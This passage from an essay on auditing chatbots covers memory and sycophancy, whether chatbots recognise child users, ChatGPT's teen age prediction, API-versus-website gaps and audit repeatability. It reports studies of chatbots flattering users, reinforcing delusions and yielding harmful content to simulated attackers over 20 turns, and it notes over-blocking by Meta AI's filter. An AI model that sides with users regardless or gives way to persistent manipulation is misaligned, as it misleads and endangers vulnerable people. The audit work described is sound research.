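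*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used such controls. The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages for synthetic personas and counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or questioned the user. The table shows the average change across 14 models, compared with no history.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
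|---|---|
| Profile of the matching persona | +6.97 percentage points |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long conversation about math, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then the same long conversation | +2.42 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A stranger's profile had little effect, so the models were probably responding to the information about the user rather than to the extra text. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Auditors who imitate memory by pasting a profile into an API query will therefore get results that depend partly on where they put it, and they may not know where the real product puts it.

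The design of the memory system also affects how a chatbot behaves. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, added several memory systems to six models and found that scores for avoiding sycophancy, repetition and irrelevant personal references fell by 26% to 61%. The systems often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, and the more sophisticated ones tended to do worse. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that even harmless memories made models more likely to comply with most kinds of harmful request, especially when the system stored detailed episodes instead of abstract summaries.

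Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on samples testing whether stored memories reinforce a user's biases. Because these samples target one particular weakness, the figure is not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

Memory could also make a chatbot safer. If someone mentioned suicidal thoughts last week, a chatbot that remembers may recognize the danger in a question that would otherwise look innocent. An auditor can test this by asking the same ambiguous question from accounts with and without the earlier disclosure.

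### Recognizing a child without acting on it

The policies of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all prohibit use by children under 13, although Google makes an exception for supervised accounts with parental consent. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether the five chatbots could recognize such children from their messages and would then block them. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments through the public websites in December 2025 and January 2026. They simulated children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11 in 720 of the experiments, and teenagers and adults in the rest for comparison.

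Some messages gave the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others only hinted at the child's age with a homework question or a favorite television show, and the researchers adjusted the spelling to match. A simulated five-year-old, for example, wrote "wat is 10–3". After each such message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

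The table shows how often the chatbots guessed an age under 13 after a single message.

| Simulated age | Message stated the age | Message only hinted at it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% |

The chatbots did better with more hints. After six hints in the same chat, they guessed correctly 42% of the time, but only 7% of the time for 11-year-olds. An 11-year-old who spells well and asks about science homework is hard for a chatbot to tell from a teenager.

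None of the chatbots blocked any of the simulated children, including those who stated their age. In two of the 720 experiments, the chatbot mentioned a trusted adult. But when the researchers instructed Gemini 3 to end a chat once it was confident the user was under 13, it did so in 59 of 60 single-message tests with a stated age.

The researchers also accuse the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because some wrote in a childish style while giving an older age or refusing to guess. This evidence is weaker because the researchers counted emojis, slang and lowercase text as childish, and a model may copy these from the messages it receives. A chatbot's answer about age may also be a poor guide to its other behavior. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) found that a model's yes-or-no answer to a question about age may conflict with the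 age it gives when asked directly.

A larger limitation is that the researchers ran the audit without logging in, because they needed more than a thousand separate sessions and could not create an account for each. Their results show that telling a chatbot one's age didn't lead to a block, but not how a company treats an account with a longer record. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's account-based age prediction to 20 January, when the audit was finished or nearly finished.

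### How ChatGPT estimates the age of an account

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the account is active and how long the account has existed. Its estimate can override the birth date the user gave. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens adds safeguards and features for users aged 13 to 17, but it is not a separate app or model.

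The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an attempt to trigger the switch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and chatted like young teenagers about puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. None of the accounts switched, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

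The chatbot evidently used the stated age in a reply while the account remained in the adult category. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes the reply, which began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." An auditor who saw only this reply might conclude that the teen protections were on.

A week of testing can't show that the system would never have switched the accounts. If it relies heavily on months of activity, these accounts gave it too little data. But a real 13-year-old who registers as an adult would spend at least that week without the teen protections.

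### What a teen persona has to include

A teen persona needs more than a convincing script. Suppose an auditor writes messages that sound like a 14-year-old's but sends them from a two-day-old account registered to an adult, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on school days. The language model may respond as if to a teenager, while the age-prediction system receives several signals that the user is an adult.

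The birth date given for a test account mainly affects which users the audit represents. A 14-year-old who registers honestly gets the teen version, while one who claims to be 19 gets it only if the system predicts that they are a minor. Both kinds of user exist, so an auditor should test them separately and report separate results.

As in TikTok audits, auditors can also use the same script and change only the declared age. If an account registered at 19 stays in the adult category, comparing it with one registered at 14 measures what the teen version changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared accounts registered at 13 and 17 and detected no meaningful difference, so the exact age within the teen category may matter little on ChatGPT.

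ChatGPT's settings show whether it currently treats an account as under 18. An auditor should record this before and after each test, because the category can change partway through. Adult testers should avoid verifying their age on a test account, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts and the auditor could no longer study it there.

On companion apps, even a stated age may have little effect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on these chatbots, quotes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage. To reproduce such a case, an auditor should state the age during the roleplay, as this user did, and not only at the start.

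### Choosing between new and used accounts

New accounts all start with an empty memory, so an auditor comparing them can more confidently attribute a difference in results to the persona. But new accounts resemble first-time users, and the worst reported cases mostly involve people who had used a chatbot for a long time. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. The people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had also returned to their chatbots many times.

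Long use can mean one very long chat or many separate ones, and these need different tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in longer conversations, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. An auditor can test this on a new account by continuing one chat for hundreds of messages. To test what a chatbot carries over between chats, the auditor needs an account with a history.

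ChatGPT's parental alerts show how hard it is to compare new and used accounts. These alerts notify a parent when OpenAI's systems detect a possible crisis on a linked teenager's account. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert, but two accounts already used for weeks of mental health tests triggered four. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

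That may be right, but the accounts differed in other ways. OpenAI told the institute that alerts work only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that. The new accounts were also free, while the used ones had paid subscriptions. The used accounts had also sent hundreds of crisis messages each, which gave them many more chances to trigger an alert.

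A cleaner test would send the same crisis messages from three groups of accounts, all on the same plan and linked for at least a day. One group would be new, another would have weeks of homework questions, and the last would have weeks of sensitive conversations. If only the last group triggered alerts, its history would probably be the reason.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) offers a way to measure how risk changes as an agent's memory grows. The researchers gave AI agents with and without memory the same stream of emails, and the agents with memory committed more safety violations. But the emails also changed over time, so a rise in violations could have come from harder emails rather than longer memory. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each with the same set of requests.

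An auditor could do something similar on ChatGPT by asking the same questions after 0, 20 and 100 conversations. Asking them in personalized temporary chats should keep them out of ChatGPT's memory. But the auditor can't save and restore that memory, and two accounts that send identical messages may end up with different memories, so the auditor needs several accounts with the same scripted history to measure the variation. If Weilnhammer and colleagues had used a separate account with weeks of history for each run of their 30 simulated users, three runs would have required 90 accounts per chatbot.

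An auditor can copy a history exactly through the API, as Jain and colleagues did with their students' chats. This is cheaper and gives every test the same starting point, but it leaves out the product's own system for deciding what to remember. A reasonable compromise is to run most tests with copied histories and repeat a smaller number on used accounts to see whether the results agree.

An account with a chat history also reproduces only the chatbot's side of a long relationship. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions or had access to their survey answers, while others used one with no personal information. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than personalization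 did.

People may treat a chatbot differently over time even if it remembers nothing about them. To measure the effect of memory, an auditor can send the same newcomer's messages from new accounts and from accounts with past conversations. To learn how the chatbot responds to someone who has relied on it for months, the auditor also has to write messages as that person would, with less explanation and more trust.

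## Do tests through a developer interface describe the chatbot the public uses?

Phones account for about two thirds of TikTok's traffic, but most audits of TikTok have used its website, which a script can open in an ordinary browser. Kaplan and colleagues say the website lacked many of the app's features until recently, and that as far as they know, nobody has established whether TikTok treats phone and web users alike. They audited the app instead, using software to swipe and tap on simulated Android phones. They also had to bypass the app's encryption safeguards to read the data it exchanged with TikTok. Pressing "Share" would have been an easier way to get each video's address, but TikTok might have treated that as a sign of interest.

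Testing a chatbot through its API is more convenient than testing TikTok through its website, but it may take auditors further from what the public sees. Many people watch TikTok on its website, while hardly anyone discusses their problems with a chatbot through an API. Yet 96% of the 113 studies in a recent review of sycophancy research relied mainly on APIs, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026).

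### What lies between the model and the user

The public website or app adds several layers around the model that the API mostly leaves out. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) therefore measures the safety of the public version and the API separately. The table shows the main differences.

| Layer | On the public website | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The company's software may choose the model and switch it during a conversation | The tester names the model |
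| System prompt | Hidden instructions from the company shape the chatbot's tone and limits | None, unless the tester writes some |
| Account information | Memory, age category and parental controls can change the reply | None |
| Filters | Separate software can block a message, stop a reply or add a crisis line | Fewer filters, and sometimes none |
| Tools | The chatbot may search the web on its own | None, unless the tester turns them on |
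| Generation settings | The company decides how random the replies are and how long the model reasons | The tester can often decide |

A model queried through the API keeps whatever caution the company trained into it. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) calls this "passive" moderation and calls anything the company adds on top "active" moderation. Active moderation is sometimes easy to see, as in July 2024, when the Copilot and Gemini websites responded to a question about elections with a stock message instead of an answer. A system prompt gives no such visible sign, so an outsider usually has to infer its effect by comparing the website with the API.

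The API doesn't give access to the model alone either. Steel and colleagues found that Google runs a child-safety filter on Gemini's API, while OpenAI sells its moderation software to developers as a separate service. Some auditors also reach the API through a broker such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the company or to another host. This could change the results again.

OpenAI has offered API versions of its models that are supposed to match the ones in ChatGPT, but the same model can behave differently without the website's other layers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that OpenAI has no API for the responses people get on ChatGPT's website, so the project had to approximate them.

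### Conversations about delusions

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how well these special API versions stand in for ChatGPT. They took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and the rest were speculative questions about topics such as AI consciousness. They used each message to start four 20-turn conversations, one for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and interface (website or API), for 56 in total.

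Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting person who could follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but should not initiate it. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next.

Two assistants graded each reply for eight behaviors. They marked every instance of a behavior and rated its strength from 1 to 3, so a reply with two instances rated 3 would score 6. The table gives the average score per reply.

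| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the API version made more referrals than the website. The two graders agreed more on help referrals than on any other behavior, so careless grading is unlikely to explain these differences.

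However, the ratio of 40 is very imprecise, because GPT-4o's website score comes from only 14 conversations and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.5. The gap for GPT-5 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4o behaved worse overall through the API, where its negative score was 12.70, compared with 7.40 on the website.

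An auditor who tested only the API would have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved its chatbot. Referrals rose from almost none with GPT-4o to 1.50 with GPT-5 through the API, but hardly changed on the public website. Negative behavior fell by 85% through the API and by 69% on the website.

The length of the test mattered too. At the start of a conversation, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than on the website, but the two converged after about 15 turns. A five-turn test would therefore have found a larger gap than a 20-turn test and made the website look safer than it was for someone who kept talking.

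Kirgis and colleagues could not determine which layer caused the differences. One possible cause is that OpenAI switches models in sensitive conversations on the website, since nothing indicates that it also does so for API queries. If OpenAI was already doing this during the test, some of the referrals credited to GPT-4o on the website may have come from a different model.

Differences between API and website results may also come from when each was tested. With the same 14 opening messages, the API version of GPT-5 showed mostly negative behavior in August 2025 but mostly positive behavior in October. If an auditor tests the API one month and the website the next, an update between the two tests could look like a difference between the interfaces.

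### The same attacks on four products

Steel and colleagues compared the interfaces using a much more hostile simulated user. They chose ten harmful aims from categories in Canada's Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers chatbots. Some aims directly involved children, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. A language model then played a determined user who tried to get the chatbot to produce the harmful content within 20 turns. The researchers ran this up to three times for each aim in English and in French, which produced 420 valid conversations, 60 for each of the seven systems.

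A separate model judged every reply. A conversation counted as a failure if the chatbot produced harmful content that the judge rated as convincing and specific.

| Product | Failures through the API | Failures on the website | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat through the API, mostly the smaller GPT-5.3-mini on the website |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | 3.5 Flash through the API, a mixture of 3.5 Flash and a lighter model on the website |
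| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 on both |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | Not disclosed |

Steel and colleagues can't tell how much of ChatGPT's drop from 62% to 38% comes from extra safeguards on the website and how much from a difference in models. The website served their free account GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the rest of the time, but they had tested a different model through the API. A smaller model might even score better partly because it is less capable. If its harmful answers are vaguer, fewer will be specific enough for the judge to count as failures.

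An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by running the same attacks on GPT-5.3-mini through the API, if OpenAI offers it there. A failure rate near 38% would suggest that the model explains most of the drop, while a rate near 62% would suggest that the website's other layers do. Whatever the cause, 38% is the better estimate of how often the free version of ChatGPT fails under this kind of attack. The estimate may be wrong for people who pay for ChatGPT, because they may get other models.

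Claude is the only product for which the researchers named the same model for both the API and the website. It failed in one of 60 conversations through the API and four of 60 on the website, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The cleanest comparison in the study therefore found no clear effect of the interface, at least for a model that resisted nearly all the attacks.

Meta AI's website had a failure rate of only 5%, but an API test could not have predicted why. A filter blocked 87% of the conversations, often in response to a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. This stopped the simulated attacker, but it could also cut off a teenager who asks an innocent question about stress at school. The researchers didn't measure how often the products refuse reasonable requests, so the failure rate gives an incomplete picture of how Meta AI treats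 young users.

Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the chatbots offered a crisis line or similar resource when the conversation was about self-harm. On the websites, Claude did so in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT in 6 and Gemini in 5. Across all systems, 49 of the self-harm conversations included a referral, but in three of those the chatbot also produced the harmful content. The referral scores alone therefore can't show that a chatbot handled a conversation safely.

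### Can API settings reproduce the website?

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the system prompt or the generation settings explain most of the gap between API and chatbot scores for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If they did, auditors could copy them and keep using the API. The paper compares seven systems on nine benchmarks, most of which measure knowledge and reasoning. The others cover social bias, sycophancy, and whether a model gives false answers when it lacks the information.

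They matched the conditions more carefully than the other two studies did. They turned off memory on the accounts, opened a new chat in a fresh browser for every question, and disabled web search where they could. To rule out updates as a cause of any differences, they sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other, much as Chandio and colleagues synchronised their pairs of YouTube puppets. They asked every question five times on each interface.

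Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites.

A gap of 3.4 points on school-style questions may not matter much to someone in distress, but the gap in sycophancy was larger and more relevant. The sycophancy test used Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they were at fault in a conflict, each paired with a version that tells the same story from the other person's side. A chatbot that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks. The seven systems did this for 21% of the pairs through the API and 33% on the websites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27% and 56%.

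The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts. This made the API's answers less consistent, much like the website's, but hardly affected accuracy. The average accuracy gap between the API and the website, regardless of which was more accurate, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the companies' real prompts could still explain more of the gap.

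Changing how randomly the model chose its words had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long it reasoned mattered in only one of eight tests. But Wang and colleagues tried these settings on just two benchmarks, neither of which measured sycophancy. The results show that an auditor can't count on reproducing the website's behavior by adjusting the API's settings, but they don't identify the cause of the gap. Despite their precautions, Wang and colleagues also could not verify that the website and the API ran the same version of each model.

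The gap also changed how the systems ranked. On the social bias benchmark, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse on the website. The rankings of the seven systems on the two interfaces had an average correlation of only 0.52. A parent or school relying on an API test could therefore choose the wrong chatbot, especially when the scores are close.

### Later comparisons

The companies have released newer models since these three studies. In November 2026, Klem and Peters published a larger comparison of social sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to protect the user's self-image when criticism would be appropriate. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, collecting 57,000 responses to posts from the same Reddit forum.

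The researchers measured four behaviors: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and siding with both people in a conflict. On average across these behaviors, three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on their websites than through their developer interfaces.

| Chatbot | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
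| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of this behavior may be harmless or even kind, since a chatbot can validate someone's feelings and still give good advice. Siding with both people in a conflict is harder to defend. DeepSeek did so for 82.3% of the pairs through the API and 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that the Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain this reversal. But the same company provides both the API and the website, so its cultural background alone can't explain why they differ.

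Klem and Peters's results for ChatGPT conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both people more often on the website than through the developer interface, by 24.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 did so slightly less often on the website, though the difference could be chance. The two studies used the same kind of test, but Klem and Peters had ten times as many pairs. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT's Enterprise subscription, and different accounts may get different versions of the product. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT between the studies. Auditors should therefore report the subscription and test dates along with the model's name.

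A chatbot's website can be more sycophantic than its API and still be stricter about forbidden content. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested sensitive statements on Gemini and ChatGPT for *Dual Standards* and found systematic differences in moderation between the websites and the APIs. According to Lantern's summary of the study, the websites were more restrictive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model judged the responses. ChatGPT's website moderated 1.4 times as many responses as its API with GPT-4o as the judge, and 15.6 times as many with Claude.

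A website with this combination might refuse to discuss methods of self-harm but agree too readily when a depressed person wants to stop seeing friends. API tests would then make the website look worse than it is on self-harm and better than it is on agreeing too readily, so no single correction could turn the API results into estimates for the website.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested seven models, including the newer GPT-6-Luna, with psychological questionnaires through both interfaces and found lower hostility scores through the API. This is further evidence that the interface matters, but a model's answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about how it treats a user. Neither this study nor the one by Klem and Peters simulated a person in distress, so neither can show whether the findings of Kirgis and colleagues hold for current models.

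All the comparisons with a stated access method tested the public chatbots through websites, not phone apps. If a company's app has different safeguards from its website, these studies would have missed the difference, just as audits of TikTok may have missed ways its app differs from its website.

### When an API test is enough

API tests are cheap and fast. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API use for their audit, including the judges. Kirgis and colleagues needed people to copy 560 exchanges by hand for the website half of their study. Wang and colleagues automated the websites but limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the sites or triggering bot detection. At that rate, running the 28,659 questions in their six general benchmarks once would have taken about 24 days, so they used 858 of them.

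The difference in effort between testing chatbot websites and testing through developer interfaces is shrinking, because both Wang and colleagues and Klem and Peters have released software that automates the websites. About 36,000 of the responses that Klem and Peters collected came from websites, but each was a reply to a single message. Long conversations take more time and are harder to resume if the website interrupts them.

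Auditors can also run experiments through the API that they can't run on a website. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, replaced a chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one to see how the conversation would continue. A user of ChatGPT's website can edit their own messages but not the chatbot's. The API is often the better choice for testing how a model responds when one such detail changes, provided that the auditor draws conclusions about the model and not the website.

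API results are also relevant to the many other apps that developers build on these models, including companion and therapy chatbots. Steel and colleagues describe the API's level of safety as a floor for these apps, because an app that adds no safeguards inherits the API's behavior. But developers can also make a model less safe. For instance, an app might instruct the model to stay in character as a romantic partner, and the model might then ignore signs that the user is a child. Because an API test covers only the model the developer started with, the finished app needs its own test.

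To support claims about what the public experiences, auditors can search for problems through the API and then repeat some of the conversations on the website. They should repeat a random selection of the conversations that went well, as well as those that went badly. If they checked only the failures, they would miss cases in which the website does worse than the API, as it did on sycophancy for most of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested.

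A comparison of the API with the public chatbot has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. With 60 conversations on each interface and failure rates near 50%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points. An auditor who finds no significant difference in a sample that small can't conclude that the API is a good substitute. Similar results on one behavior, such as crisis referrals, also don't show that results will be similar on another, such as sycophancy.

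Auditors can't use an API to test safeguards that depend on a user's account, such as ChatGPT's teen version and parental alerts. They have to use the consumer product for those.

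## Can an audit be repeated, and how long do its findings hold?

An audit describes a product as it was when it was tested. TikTok may change its recommender a week later, and OpenAI may replace the model behind ChatGPT. Someone reading a two-year-old audit therefore needs to know whether it was right at the time and whether it is still right. Researchers normally check a study by repeating it, but if a repeated audit gives a different result, the original may have been wrong or the product may have changed.

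### Repeating two TikTok audits

The most detailed attempt to repeat earlier audits is *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, in which Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tried to repeat two studies in January and February 2025. Boeker and Urman had run the first, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, in the summer of 2021. The second, by Vombatkere and colleagues, had found that 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos shown to a new account reflected the user's interests. The project took about nine person-months of work over five months.

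Gaps in the earlier studies' materials caused part of the delay. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but it lacked essential parts, such as a description of the database. The link to the other study's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long the bots watched videos in some tests, and sometimes contradicted the code. Nobody could redo the original calculations because the records of which videos were recommended to the earlier bots were unavailable.

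TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, far more than in the earlier studies. The structure of its web pages changed several times during the project and differed between countries, which broke the bots' software. Some of the 2021 bots had simulated an interest in that summer's European football championship, so the new bots had to simulate other interests.

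TikTok banned five of the bots' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit there. The researchers suspect that the bans were triggered by their proxy servers, which make a bot appear to be in another country, because some were not where the provider said they were.

Once the bots worked, each test account ran alongside a control account for four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. Mosnar and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier findings. Location still had a strong effect, and about 36% of videos matched the interests of bots that chose videos by topic. But they found that watching videos influenced the feed most, whereas Boeker and Urman had found that following creators did.

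The researchers then used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The watch histories matched the bots' viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that had used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The recommender may therefore never have received many of the bots' likes and follows. If so, a fault in the website may explain why following no longer ranked first, and TikTok may still give it as much weight as before. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this risk by auditing the app.

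### How the metric can change the finding

The researchers used three measures of personalization to compare watching with the more deliberate actions of liking and following. The result depended on the measure, even with the same bots and the same videos.

| Measure | Reasoning behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in average view counts | Personalized videos are more niche | Random likes and follows had a large effect, random longer watching had none |
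| Similarity of hashtags to the control account's | Personalized feeds drift apart | Watching had the largest effect |
| Share of videos on the bot's interests | Personalized feeds contain more of them | Watching led at first, but liking overtook it after about 1,000 videos |

An auditor who looked only at view counts could have published the opposite conclusion to one who looked only at hashtags. The hashtag result is also weaker than it sounds, because the similarity between the watching accounts and their controls fell by only one to two percentage points during the test, and the researchers ran most scenarios just once. The late rise for liking is puzzling too if TikTok wasn't registering the likes.

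The paper's most striking comparison has a similar problem, because it uses a different measure for each year. Mosnar and colleagues report that the similarity between the feeds of identical accounts fell from 35% in 2021 to about 10% in 2025, and conclude that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse. The 35% was the share of posts that two feeds had in common. According to the paper's description of its method, the 10% is the average similarity between the hashtags of every video in one feed and those of every video in the other. Suppose two accounts receive the same 250 videos, each with a different hashtag. They have 100% of their posts in common, but only 250 of the 62,500 possible pairs match, so the second measure gives 0.4%. The paper also reports similarities of 25% to 38% for another group of identical control accounts. TikTok's feeds may well have become more varied,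 but we can't tell from comparing these two numbers.

Auditors can limit this problem by choosing their measures before they see the data. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) fixed three topics and three outcomes in a public plan, then reported all nine combinations, corrected for multiple tests. Such a plan prevents an auditor from reporting only the most dramatic results, though it doesn't guarantee that any of the measures is good.

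### Three ways to repeat an audit

Repeating an audit can mean at least three things: redoing the analysis on saved data, running the same protocol again, or testing the same conclusion with another design. Each detects different errors, and some are harder than others when the product keeps changing.

| Kind of repetition | What it can reveal | Does a changing product allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, analyzed again | Mistakes in the calculations, or dependence on one metric | Yes, if the auditor saved everything |
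| Same protocol, run again | Chance results, or a change in the product | Yes, but only a quick rerun tests the original finding |
| Different design, same question | A result that depends on one method | Yes, but it should run at about the same time |

A complete record includes the content itself, because links and identifiers may stop working. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers looked up posts that TikTok and Instagram had shown their test accounts months earlier. Some were unavailable because users had deleted or hidden them or moderators had removed them.

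Quick reruns are the best protection against chance. Mosnar and colleagues ran some of their scenarios twice within a short period and found no significant differences. Boeker and Urman noticed that the difference between two accounts' TikTok feeds dropped sharply around the end of some weeks. They attributed the drops to software releases and adjusted their figures to remove them. If they were right, even a study lasting a few weeks covers several versions of the app.

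Attempts to check the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 experiment show why it matters when an audit with a different design is run. In November 2021, four months after the Journal published its results, Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to reproduce the bot that had ended up with a feed full of sad videos. The Journal's bot was shown its first sad video within three minutes. Aarne's bot was shown its first depression-related video after about 700 others, and only one more in almost six hours. The feeds of bots with other interests, such as school or Finnish politics, also showed little or no personalization.

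*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and also found strong personalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo decided which videos matched a bot's topic, and the bot rewatched and liked each of them and followed its creator. TikTok usually began to recommend more videos on the bot's topic within 200 videos. Over the whole experiment, 67% of the videos shown to bots interested in gaming were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to bots interested in food were about food.

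Aarne thinks TikTok changed its algorithm in response to the Journal. But Aarne's depression bot gave TikTok only two signals of interest in a single run, and it wasn't logged in because TikTok required a US phone number. Baumann and colleagues chose common topics so that their bots could signal their interests quickly. The algorithm may have changed between the studies, or Aarne's bots may have sent too weak a signal. Nobody can now run both designs on the TikTok of November 2021 to find out.

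### Silent updates and retired models

AI companies often keep older chatbot models available through their APIs for a while, so an auditor can test the old and new versions with the same messages in the same month. Auditors of TikTok can't do this, because TikTok doesn't let anyone use its 2021 algorithm. A chatbot's public website usually doesn't let users choose between old and new versions either.

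Some of the API's model names, though, are aliases that the company can point to a new version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. All nine companies they examined also offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a query was the one described in a safety report. None of the seven companies with a public chatbot disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was running.

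A company can also change the hidden instructions, filters or hardware around a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of the reply. If the average probabilities shifted more than chance would explain, something had probably changed. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 API services, they detected 37 likely changes.

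This method works only for APIs that reveal the probabilities, and it can't be used on a chatbot's website. It also detects changes in hardware that a user might never notice. An auditor could rerun the safety conversations whenever it detects a change.

Some changes in a chatbot's behavior are large enough for users to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting can also stop code from running as written, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 got worse at programming. Kirgis and colleagues saw GPT-5's behavior in conversations about delusions reverse within two months, even though the API name stayed the same.

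Companies eventually retire their models, and other researchers can then repeat an audit only if the developer has published the model itself. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026. Within four weeks, the API service it used had withdrawn the name of one of them, Qwen 3.8 Max, but other researchers could still run the model because its developer had published it.

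### Telling an update from chance

A chatbot's answers vary even when nobody has updated it. At each step, the model gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a score *z*. The software then picks one at random, with these probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

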